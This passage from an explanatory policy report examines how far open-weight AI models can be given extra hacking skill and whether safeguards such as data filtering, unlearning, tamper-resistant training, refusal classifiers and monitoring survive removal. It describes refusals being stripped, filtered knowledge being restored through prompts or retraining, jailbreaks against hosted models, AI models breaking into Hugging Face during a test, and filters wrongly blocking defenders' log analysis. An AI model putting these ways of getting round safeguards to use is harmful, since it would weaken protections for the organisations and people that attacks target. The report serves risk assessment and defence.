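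OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either subject, even after this training. Three outside reviewers, the evaluators METR and SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, examined the experiment's method but did not repeat the cyber training. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent.

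OpenAI's researchers later published the study at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. They had ended the original abstract by saying that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the conference version, they conclude instead that the "net new harm" from the release is limited.

### Why the gains were small

The released gpt-oss model never refused any of the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals for further training to remove. By contrast, it refused every question in one set about biological threats and scored zero, while the altered version scored above the human expert baseline. OpenAI's researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing.

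Browsing added little to the model's hacking ability. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to use it in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

The model failed mostly because it misjudged how long commands would take, had trouble with its tools, made poor use of hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. These weaknesses have little to do with security. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks of many kinds, so the researchers were not surprised that training on a few hundred security challenges didn't fix them. Irregular blamed similar weaknesses for the failures of other models in 2025.

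The researchers also tried methods other than reinforcement learning. They trained the model on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and separately had it choose among several possible next moves at each step. None of these methods raised the score by more than four percentage points.

An attacker might still do better than OpenAI did. OpenAI acknowledges that its training set was small and uneven, with plenty of cryptography but no real zero-days. It gave the model simple tools, although other work had found that more elaborate setups help. The ranges were also too hard to reveal small improvements. If training had taken the model from the second step of an attack to the eighth, the model would still have scored zero.

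### Whether the result applies to the models of late 2026

The conclusion about gpt-oss combined two findings, that the model started at a low level and that further training added little. The strongest open-weight models no longer start at a low level. The AI Security Institute describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5 on the institute's new ranges. OpenAI's researchers had already warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace.

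There is also good evidence that post-training can add a lot of attack skill to an existing model. Kimi's launch post for K3.1 Pro says that each increase in reinforcement learning brought "stable, predictable returns", and the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's exploit test, up from K3's 33.3%. Z.ai's ExploitBench scores more than doubled between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, also through post-training.

These results are compatible with OpenAI's, because Moonshot trained K3 on hundreds of kinds of task, while OpenAI's imagined attacker trained a model mainly on contest challenges. Together, the results suggest that narrow security training does little for a model that handles long tasks badly, and that broad training can help a lot. A criminal group would find broad training much harder to organise, because it needs a huge variety of tasks, reliable automatic scoring and a lot of computing, but the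 group can wait for a developer to do that work and publish the weights.

Narrow training may also have become more useful since 2025. As developers fix the general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back, more of a model's remaining failures may come from missing security knowledge, which narrow training could supply. But a model that already solves most of a test has little room to improve on it. The gpt-oss experiment doesn't show which of these is true, because gpt-oss still had those general weaknesses.

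Anyone who repeated the study would need harder tests. According to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), the best agents can now reliably solve most contest challenges in binary exploitation, the category where agents took longest to reach that level. The exceptions include the hardest attacks on operating-system kernels and challenges involving obscure targets with little public documentation. Obscure targets are the greater worry for open-weight models, because an attacker with private knowledge of an obscure industrial system could train a downloaded model on that knowledge.

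### What a budget of $36 bought

A much cheaper experiment seems at first to contradict OpenAI's. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), most of them at Princeton, tested how much an attacker could improve a security agent with eight hours on one high-end chip. The attacker could spend less than $36 and had no help from people or stronger models. The researchers used an open-weight coding model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters and tested it on 36 challenges from a contest for high-school students.

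The agent solved 58% of the challenges on a single attempt. Within the budget, the researchers raised that score by more than 40% in relative terms, which implies at least 81%, or about 29 challenges instead of 21.

Most of that gain came from methods other than training. The researchers compared five approaches: more attempts, longer attempts, instructions that the model rewrote after each failure, a redesigned working procedure, and further training on the model's own successes. Rewriting the instructions helped most, and allowing more or longer attempts also helped considerably. Redesigning the procedure and training the model further both have to happen before an attack begins, and they use up much of a small budget.

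After training on only 33 of its own successful attempts, the model did better on challenges that were not in its training data. With longer training, its attempts became more alike and retrying helped less.

This result differs from OpenAI's partly because the two teams counted differently. Wei and colleagues measured improvement from a single-attempt baseline, so their 40% includes the benefit of retrying. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts both before and after training, so its starting score already included that benefit. OpenAI also used professional challenges instead of high-school ones, and a model that had already had far more reinforcement learning.

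The 40% figure probably overstates what an attacker could expect. Wei and colleagues picked the best setting for each approach on the same 36 challenges they used to measure the gain, which favours settings that did well by chance. The figure also applies only where an attacker can start again freely, for example when studying a copy of a program on a private machine. A live system may lock an account or alert its owner after a few failures, so the attacker may get only one try, and preparation matters more.

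Hacking is unusually well suited to this kind of improvement because success is easy to recognise. Each attempt either extracts the secret from the program or fails, so an attacker can automatically discard the failures and learn from the successes. Wei and colleagues add that the possible profits could justify budgets far larger than the one they used.

### Gains from better tools and more attempts

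Attack skill can also improve without changes to a model's weights. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (2026) compares ten models from seven providers on 200 challenges from university hacking contests. Giving the models a computer with more than 100 security programs already installed raised the success rate by 9.5 percentage points compared with an ordinary computer. The best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, solved 59% of the challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 52%. The cheapest, Gemini 3 Flash, cost five cents per solved challenge.

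Automatically written instructions and tips for each category of challenge often lowered scores when the models already had good tools. Better instructions did help most in the Princeton study, but Wei and colleagues' model rewrote its instructions based on how it had failed, which gave it new information about the particular challenge. Their model was also weaker, so it may have had more to gain from guidance.

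Attack skill also depends on how developers organise the system around a model. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that one system solved 13.5% of the challenges in the same benchmark and a later one solved 19.0%. The survey attributes the improvement to the later system's design, which divides the work among three agents. The ten-model study built on that design, and its best model solved 59%, 40 points more. Perhaps a quarter of that increase came from the better-equipped computer, and most of the rest probably came from stronger models.

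A contest that pitted AI agents against human teams gives more direct evidence. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes 12 autonomous entrants, made by combining each of four agent systems with each of three models. The average success rates were:

| Model | Challenges solved, average of four agent systems |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.3% |
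| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.7% |

Good tools help a capable model but can't make up for a weak one. With the weakest model, all the agent systems did badly, and the differences between them largely disappeared. One proprietary system scored 4,900 points with Sonnet 4.5 but only 1,100 with Haiku 3.5. The percentages are consistent with a set of just 17 challenges, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the drop from the strongest model to the weakest is too large to dismiss.

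More attempts are the simplest improvement of all. If a model solves a challenge with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance per attempt | After 12 attempts | After 367 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | over 99% |
| 5% | 46% | over 99% |
| 1% | 11% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 31% |

The last column uses an estimate from the gpt-oss study, in which OpenAI's researchers extended their curve and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. If the model had a 1% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, it would almost certainly solve it within 367 attempts. Its chance on most of the remaining quarter must therefore be far below 1%, and for those challenges an attacker needs a better model or more knowledge. The researchers thought hundreds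 of attempts might be practical for a well-funded group searching public source code for flaws, but would deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

Longer attempts also have diminishing returns. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, researchers tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges, a corporate network and an industrial control system. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the computation used, and they saw no plateau. At that rate, each tenfold increase in computation yields about the same improvement, so further progress becomes steeply more expensive.

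For an attacker with little money, retries and good tools are a better first purchase than training, because they work immediately and need no machine-learning expertise. Training becomes more attractive when the attacker can't retry or wants to use the same improvement against many targets. Whoever trains the model then pays for an improvement that benefits every later user.

### Restoring what Moonshot removed

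Kimi K3.1 Pro suits an experiment on restoring skill because Moonshot also tested an unpublished version that kept the security material. That version scored 90.5%, compared with 81.0% for the released one. If refusals didn't affect either score, further training could restore up to 9.5 percentage points on this test, and any gain beyond that would count as adding skill rather than restoring it.

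Nobody appears to have published such an experiment by early December 2026, a month after Moonshot released the weights. The AI Security Institute's tests don't supply the missing evidence. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, quotes the institute as saying that the model refused none of its cyber tasks and that testers didn't need to modify it. Each successful attack on the simulated networks cost about $42. An attacker who can already get that result has little reason to pay to restore the missing skill unless it matters for a particular target.

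OpenAI had roughly halved several biological datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining. In the gpt-oss study, its researchers removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in this way, and compared the two. Gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the cut apparently had little effect. The researchers suggest that an attacker might gain little by putting the data back. Moonshot's removal had a larger measured effect, though on a small test, and knowledge of biology may not behave like skill at writing exploits.

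To test whether further training restores lost attack skill, a laboratory would need to give one copy of K3.1 Pro more security training and a second copy the same amount of ordinary coding practice. If both improved equally, the cause would be general practice, and the experiment would provide no evidence about restoration. Moonshot would also have to run its unpublished version on the same tests to show how much skill there was to regain. The laboratory could publish its results without the altered weights or a detailed method, as OpenAI did.

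The most useful result would be the cost of reaching the unpublished version's score. If it took only a few thousand dollars, leaving out security data late in training would protect about as well as refusals do. If it took millions, most criminals couldn't afford to restore the skill, at least until someone who could afford it shared the result. If the retrained model scored well above the unpublished version, both of Moonshot's scores would understate the worst case.

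## Can safeguards be made to last in open weights?

Researchers have not yet tried to restore Kimi K3.1 Pro's missing exploit skill, but they have run similar tests in other subjects, mostly biology. These tests measure *tamper resistance*, the amount of further training that a safeguard in the weights survives. Researchers usually count that training in tokens of text or in steps, where a step is one update of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.

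Developers can try to make safeguards more durable than ordinary refusals in three ways. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. They can use unlearning to try to remove the knowledge from a finished model. Or they can train the model so that later attempts to change it fail or ruin it.

### Leaving dangerous material out

The best-known test of data filtering is about biological weapons, not hacking. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version of the filter a small classifier then restored some that looked harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing used for training. The stricter version, without the classifier,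 removed 8.4% of the documents from pretraining and 9.4% from the next training stage.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless topics that stand in for dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest answer would have got 46% of the original questions right, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models knew much less about these topics than the unfiltered models but did just as well on unrelated tests.

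O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on biological texts of the kind they had removed. The models substantially resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models. More than a year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still cites this result as evidence for filtering.

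Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.06% of the 550 billion that each model saw in training, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that it is not a large amount in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such retraining run takes about ten chip-hours and costs $50, if suitable texts are already available. That condition matters in biology, because the collection of texts and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Most of the protection therefore comes from the scarcity of the texts, and very little from the price of computing.

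Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded virus proteins. The filtering was quite selective. As the models grew, filtered ones improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in virus proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. But retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing cost at most about $80 at the largest size.

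A finer filter can do more. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A news report about a war may contain two sentences about an infectious disease, and their method can drop those sentences and keep the rest. Let *C* be the computing used to train the filtered model, and *C*₀ the computing with which an unfiltered model gets equally good at predicting medical text. The effect of the filter is then

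slowdown = *C* / *C*₀.

For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering documents caused a slowdown of about 30-fold, and filtering tokens caused one of more than 7,000-fold. The token-filtered model scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. Its performance dropped slightly in biology and not noticeably in more distant subjects.

The slowdown shows how little medicine the model learned, not how hard it is to teach it medicine afterwards. Restoring the token-filtered model took 13 times as many tokens as restoring a model treated with a leading unlearning method. For the document-filtered model, the ratio was only 1.5, far below the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering over post-training safeguards. The studies differ in subject, model size and the method they compared filtering with, so the size of filtering's advantage is still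 uncertain.

It is also unclear how the cost of restoration would grow with the size of the model. The computing for a retraining run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, *N*, times the number of tokens, *D*. Starting from the $50 estimate, the cost would be about

$50 × (*N* / 6.9 billion) × (*D* / 300 million).

For a model the size of GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, this gives about $5,500 if *D* stays the same and about $600,000 if *D* grows in proportion to *N*. Dividing the compute Maiwald and colleagues report by model size suggests *D* rose two- to fourfold between 150 million and 650 million parameters, then roughly levelled off. Protein models are a poor guide to coding models a few hundred times larger, so neither figure is a forecast. But the lower figure is close to what Anthropic spent removing GLM-5.3's refusals, and many criminal groups could not afford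 the higher one.

### Confining knowledge so that it can be deleted

When the classifier in the *Deep Ignorance* study caught 98% of hazardous texts, only 44% of the texts it flagged were hazardous. A looser filter would discard less useful data but let through more hazardous text, and large models may learn a lot from even a small amount of it.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, try to reduce this problem by reserving a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on a text labelled as dangerous, only the reserved part may change, and the developer sets that part to zero after training. Texts that the classifier missed also tend to change the reserved part, because it already handles the subject, so zeroing it also removes some of what the model learned from them.

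The method was tested on biology, using a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the deleted knowledge took 92 million tokens, about the same as after filtering (85 to 92 million) and far more than after unlearning (13 million). The method removed more biology than filtering did for a given loss of other knowledge, but training took 6% more compute to reach the same level of general knowledge.

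*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once, each with its own removable module, and to models of up to 5 billion parameters. From a single training run, a developer could publish a model without its virology module, for instance, and keep the complete version for trusted users. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering the data. However, the researchers tested durability with only about half a million tokens of retraining, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect more retraining to restore some of the lost ability.

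### Unlearning

Unlearning starts from a finished model, so a developer doesn't have to repeat an expensive pretraining run for every new concern. The developer trains the model to do badly on a chosen subject while keeping its performance on everything else. Some methods target the model's answers, while others scramble the internal activity that the subject produces so that the model can't use the information it has stored.

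Knowledge of a subject is hard to remove from a network because it is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, distinguish three depths of removal. At the shallowest, the model only stops giving the answers. At the next, its internal representation of the subject gets weaker. With true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one that never trained on the material. None of the methods in their survey, which covers work up to mid-2026, reaches true forgetting, and they consider that the minimum for hazardous knowledge. They add that the usual tests detect the shallowest kind of removal well but can't certify that the knowledge is gone.

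The durability results fit this assessment. Casper and colleagues report that developers of these methods, and of safeguards designed to resist tampering, often claim the protections withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers tested the methods, the best lasted only several hundred training steps. The longer-lasting methods usually greatly reduced the model's general knowledge and fluency.

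### Training a model to resist change

In the third approach, the developer simulates tampering during training and rewards the model for staying safe afterwards. In 2023, Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models", which would be hard to adapt to harmful uses. Dozens of methods followed, but their inventors tested them in such different ways that nobody could compare the results.

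*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran a common test of nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of them specially hardened. It scored the results from 0 (safe) to 1 (fully and convincingly harmful), and counted a result only if the altered model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge. Every model, hardened or not, had a worst-case score above 0.74.

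The hardened model that did best, trained with a method called TAR, had a worst case 0.12 lower than the same model without TAR. But it scored about 18% on the general-knowledge test before tampering, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers, so few people would choose to download the model.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven hardening methods to three models themselves, and none withstood full-strength tampering. One method is meant to make a model lose its general abilities if someone retrains it for harm, leaving it useless to the attacker. On two of the models, the average harm score with this method was within 0.04 of the score without any hardening. Two other methods cut the Llama models' general-knowledge scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet the average harm score after malicious tampering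 was still at least 0.70.

The results were better against much weaker tampering, with at most 64 training steps on mostly harmless data. One carefully tuned method cut an Alibaba model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07, but a Llama model's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Such methods may therefore help a company avoid accidentally removing a model's refusals while adapting it to its business, but they offer little protection against someone trying to remove them.

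The table gives the strongest results for each approach. Only the last two rows include subjects other than biology and medicine.

| Approach | Source | Further training survived | Cost in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | O'Brien and colleagues | Up to 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens | None observed |
| Filtering tokens | Rathi and Radford | 13 times as many tokens as unlearning | Slight loss in biology |
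| Confining and deleting | Shilov and colleagues | 92 million tokens | 6% more computing for the same ability |
| Unlearning | Casper and colleagues | Several hundred steps in outside tests | Often large when it lasts longer |
| Tamper-resistant training | Hossain and colleagues | Some benefit within 64 steps, none at full strength | In the worst cases, more than 35 points on a knowledge test |

### Why hacking is harder than biology

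Biology is a favourable subject for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the documents, such as facts about particular viruses. They think it works badly for general tendencies, such as using offensive language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Attack skill shares features with both. The details of one browser's defences are precise and appear in few places, but a model can learn to find flaws from almost any bug report or repair, as the missing length check illustrated.

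A filter's mistakes therefore do more damage in a coding model. The strict biological filter removed many harmless documents without visible damage, because a model doesn't need papers about viruses to answer questions on history or physics. An equally crude security filter would remove material that teaches debugging, and a narrower one may leave most of the attack skill in place, as Moonshot's removal did.

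Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem. They give offensive hacking and defensive security as an example of abilities so closely related that filtering training data may not limit one without limiting the other. They also ask whether a model can develop dangerous abilities from data that a filter correctly passed as harmless. This seems likely in software, given how much a model can learn from ordinary bug fixes.

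The published results on security mostly avoid the difficult part, which is separating offensive skill from ordinary coding ability. Roland and colleagues included a cybersecurity module, but they filled it with research papers and left ordinary code in the main network. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes an unlearning method that greatly lowered a model's score on questions about offensive security and hardly affected its answers about computing in general. This is the best evidence that the two can be separated. However, the test measures only what a model can state about attacks. A model could forget a technique's name and description and still rediscover it while working on a program.

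Attackers would also find it easier to replace the data a developer left out in security than in biology, where the missing texts are scarce and only an expert can judge them. Much of the equivalent security material is public because defenders need it. A model can also check by itself whether an exploit worked, whereas checking a biological method requires a laboratory. The strongest argument for filtering in biology is that good data is hard to find, and that argument is therefore much weaker for most kinds of hacking.

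Someone can get around data filtering without retraining the model by putting the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the summary. Models trained on filtered data did well when they could read the summary. An unlearning method called circuit breaking stopped models from using the summary, but no combination of safeguards held in the hardest test.

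O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a text could simply read it, so the model may add little. This is more reassuring in biology, where someone still has to do the laboratory work, than in software, where a coding agent can read a vulnerability report and then write and test the exploit itself. Developers also can't easily train a coding model to ignore security texts, because maintainers will give it the same report and ask for a repair.

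A model that has access to a text may still not use it well. OpenAI's gpt-oss rarely found anything useful when it browsed the web during hacking contests. Human experts search more effectively than beginners, and Casper and colleagues note that nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of large models. If it is, a model without security training would remain at some disadvantage even if it could look things up. The disadvantage would probably shrink as models get better at long tasks, because they could make more mistakes and still succeed.

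### How to test whether a safeguard lasts

The gap between inventors' claims and outside results suggests that someone other than the developer should test durability. Casper and colleagues want testers to try the full range of ways to change a model, because a safeguard that survives one may fail against another, and small differences in how testers retrain the model can change the result. They also point out that steps, tokens, computing and human effort are different measures of how hard a safeguard is to remove. Ten thousand steps on a small model may take less money and skill than a hundred on a very large one, so a useful test report would give all four.

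Testers also have to check how capable the model remains after its safeguards are removed. When Hossain and colleagues ignored this and maximised harmful answers, one Alibaba model's general-knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%. The model agreed to every request but would have been little help to a criminal. For a coding model, the check should include real programming tasks. The attack test should use working exploits or cyber ranges, with security documents available in some runs.

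Few developers publish anything of this kind. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. For six of them, they found some mention of choosing training data with safety in mind, usually in a few sentences or a paragraph. They found no mention of tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing an altered version. Developers may have done more than they reported, but outsiders can't check. In principle, cryptographic methods could let a developer prove that it had left certain data out, but they require far too much computation for training runs of this size.

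A developer who filters training data may not learn that the filter failed until the end of a long training run. Most of the evidence on filtering comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need much stricter filters.

### What partial safeguards can still do

De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, calls it technically infeasible to require developers to prevent changes to weights they have published. Casper and colleagues accept, correctly, that absolute prevention is infeasible, but reply that a safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable. Each measure adds some cost or delay, and several together may add a lot. Özcan and colleagues accept that current methods either weaken useful abilities or don't last, but think it is too early to give up on them.

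Some evidence supports combining safeguards. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to their filtered models, the combination resisted some attacks better than either safeguard alone. But an attacker with a private copy can work on one safeguard at a time for as long as necessary, with no risk of detection, so the costs of undoing them generally add rather than multiply. Two safeguards that cost $5,000 each to undo would cost $10,000 to undo together.

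Cost is also a weaker obstacle when one group can pay it and share the result, as happened with the removal of GLM-5.3's refusals. Removing refusals is a fairly standard job that hobbyists do for many models, but restoring a missing skill may be different. Rebuilding specialised attack skill would take well-chosen data and people who can tell whether the model has learned it, and those people may prefer to sell the result or keep it. Delaying the wide release of a restored version by some months would be worthwhile, even if a determined state could restore the skill at once.

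Delay is most plausible for knowledge that few programmers need and few public documents contain, such as the workings of a particular industrial controller. Roland and colleagues report an encouraging result for a module that held code in Lisp, a rarely used programming language they chose to represent a niche or private body of code. Removing the module left the model's ability to predict mainstream code largely intact. They didn't test whether the model could write working programs, and they didn't make a serious effort to restore the skill. A developer could repeat the experiment with documents on industrial control systems and test the resulting model on a cyber range to find out whether narrow removal protects the equipment that is hardest to repair.

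## What refusals do when the developer keeps the weights

Refusal training can achieve more in a closed model than in one people can download. A customer of a closed model can reword a request but can't retrain the model, so the training doesn't have to survive tampering, and external safeguards can catch some of what it misses. Someone who downloads a model can work on its safeguards in private for as long as the job takes.

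### The model's own refusal

In 2026, SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 on offensive-security tasks, and GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the benchmark, according to The Next Web, which relied on a report by TechCrunch. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 in ability. CAISI rated it lower, finding its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. In the terms of the FAR.AI study, GLM-5.2 had the higher effective dangerous capability despite being the weaker model, because its compliance was 100% and that of Opus 4.7 was close to zero.

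A benchmark normally states its tasks openly, so the comparison is a good guide to what happens when someone simply asks for help with an attack, but a poor guide to how well Opus 4.7 would resist someone who kept trying. It also doesn't separate the model's trained refusals from the filters Anthropic added. That difference matters in the dispute over open weights because only the trained refusals would remain if Anthropic published the model.

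### Filters on requests and answers

The next layer is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check the traffic and block what looks dangerous. Anthropic has described how it wants the security classifiers on Claude Fable 5 to behave. They sort requests into four categories, two of them "dual use", meaning the work can serve attackers or defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
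|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests (authorised trial attacks), writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
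| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

No classifier can judge every request correctly. Anthropic therefore adds what it calls a safety margin, so a request must look very clearly safe to get through. A wider margin blocks more attackers but also more honest users. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

Even an accurate filter will mostly block honest people, because they send most of the requests. Suppose one security request in 1,000 comes from a criminal, and a filter blocks 99% of criminal requests and 5% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 99 of the 100 criminal ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 honest ones, or about 50 honest requests for each criminal one. The real rates are unknown, but most blocked requests will be honest wherever criminals are rare.

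The boundary also depends on what other developers release. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding a flaw only if other widely available models can't find it. If many models can find a flaw, Anthropic thinks it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too. So each time someone publishes a stronger open-weight model, Anthropic has less reason to restrict its own models.

Anthropic applies the same principle in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker can find it. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have rated serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every security scanner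 detects the flaw.

### Accounts, monitoring and bans

Account checks are meant to tie requests to a person or company, but ordinary sign-up does this only loosely. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which wouldn't look strange for a working programmer. If three companies could open that many fraudulent accounts, a criminal who loses one can probably open another.

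Monitoring is slower than filtering but can draw on much more evidence. A filter has to decide about a request within moments, while an investigator can look back over weeks of activity. Uren's example of a hacker who used closed models over more than 1,000 sessions, of which the models flagged ten requests, illustrates the difference. Flags that rare hardly slow an attacker down, but they may be enough to raise an alarm. If each session has a 1% chance of producing a flag, the chance of at least one flag in *n* sessions is

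1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 63% after 100 sessions and 95% after 300. The harder part is deciding which flags to follow up, since people who test security for a living will set off plenty of them.

A developer can fix a closed model after release. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic brought back Fable 5 after a jailbreak had led the US government to restrict access. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocked that jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This figure doesn't show how well the classifier would block new techniques.

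Determined users still get past such safeguards. FAR.AI found hundreds of broadly applicable jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The developer can still act once it notices misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used Claude Code, its tool for programmers, and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group's human operators chose about 30 organisations around the world as targets, and reviewed and directed the software's work at several points. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Over the next ten days Anthropic traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

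The safeguards had failed the organisations already broken into. Anthropic could only limit the damage by cutting off the group's access and warning the victims, some of whom might otherwise have learned of the intrusion much later. If the group had run an open-weight model on private machines, Anthropic would have had no record from which to identify victims. The group could presumably have moved to such a model after the ban, although the open models of 2025 were much weaker than today's.

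Anthropic knew about the campaign because its own systems recorded it. An attacker who runs an open-weight model leaves no such record with the developer, so closed models will be overrepresented in public reports of AI-assisted attacks even if criminals use both kinds equally.

### What strict filters cost defenders

In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the intruder as OpenAI's models, which were taking part in a security test. A developer's safeguards on customer accounts don't necessarily cover the models it runs internally.

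After an intrusion, Hugging Face's staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried Claude Opus and Fable, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the timeline, work out which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) estimates that this took hours rather than the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the stolen credentials in the log also stayed on the company's systems.

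Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response among the benign uses of Fable 5, so by its own standard the blocks were mistakes. Such mistakes are hard to avoid, because an investigator who asks what a malicious command does has to include the command, and an intruder who wants to improve it may send almost the same text. Hugging Face advised defenders to choose a capable model that they can run themselves and to test it before they need it. It did not conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards.

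The problem also arises outside emergencies. Sebastian van de Meer, who writes a German blog on security and system administration, was working with Claude Opus 5.5 in September when its safeguards stopped an answer and an older model, Opus 4.8, took over. Van de Meer (2026) explains in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved notes, so material the user never typed can trigger a block. Falling back to a weaker model is less disruptive than a flat refusal, and the customer can also edit the request and try Opus 5.5 again, but the block still interrupts the work.

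Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Earlier that year, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong and precise enough for the general release of a model like Mythos, and that to its knowledge no other developer did either. A developer that can't achieve both can make its safeguards stronger by making them less precise, and Fable 5's wide margin is an example of that choice.

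A test that counts only refused attacks would give a high score to a model that refused every question containing the word "exploit", even though that model would also refuse legitimate security work. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), a project to collect evidence for the European Union's rules on AI, therefore measures both kinds of refusal. One of its tests uses requests for help with attacks and rates each reply on a scale from a flat refusal to a complete answer with working code. Another uses legitimate security questions that a model ought to answer. SaferAI's comparison has no equivalent of the second test, so it can't show how much useful work Opus 4.7 would also have refused.

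### Access for verified defenders

If a developer can't tell from the text of a request whether it comes from an attacker or a defender, it can try to find out who is asking. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that loosen safeguards for people they have vetted.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October. All of them cover the company's most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.2.

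| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
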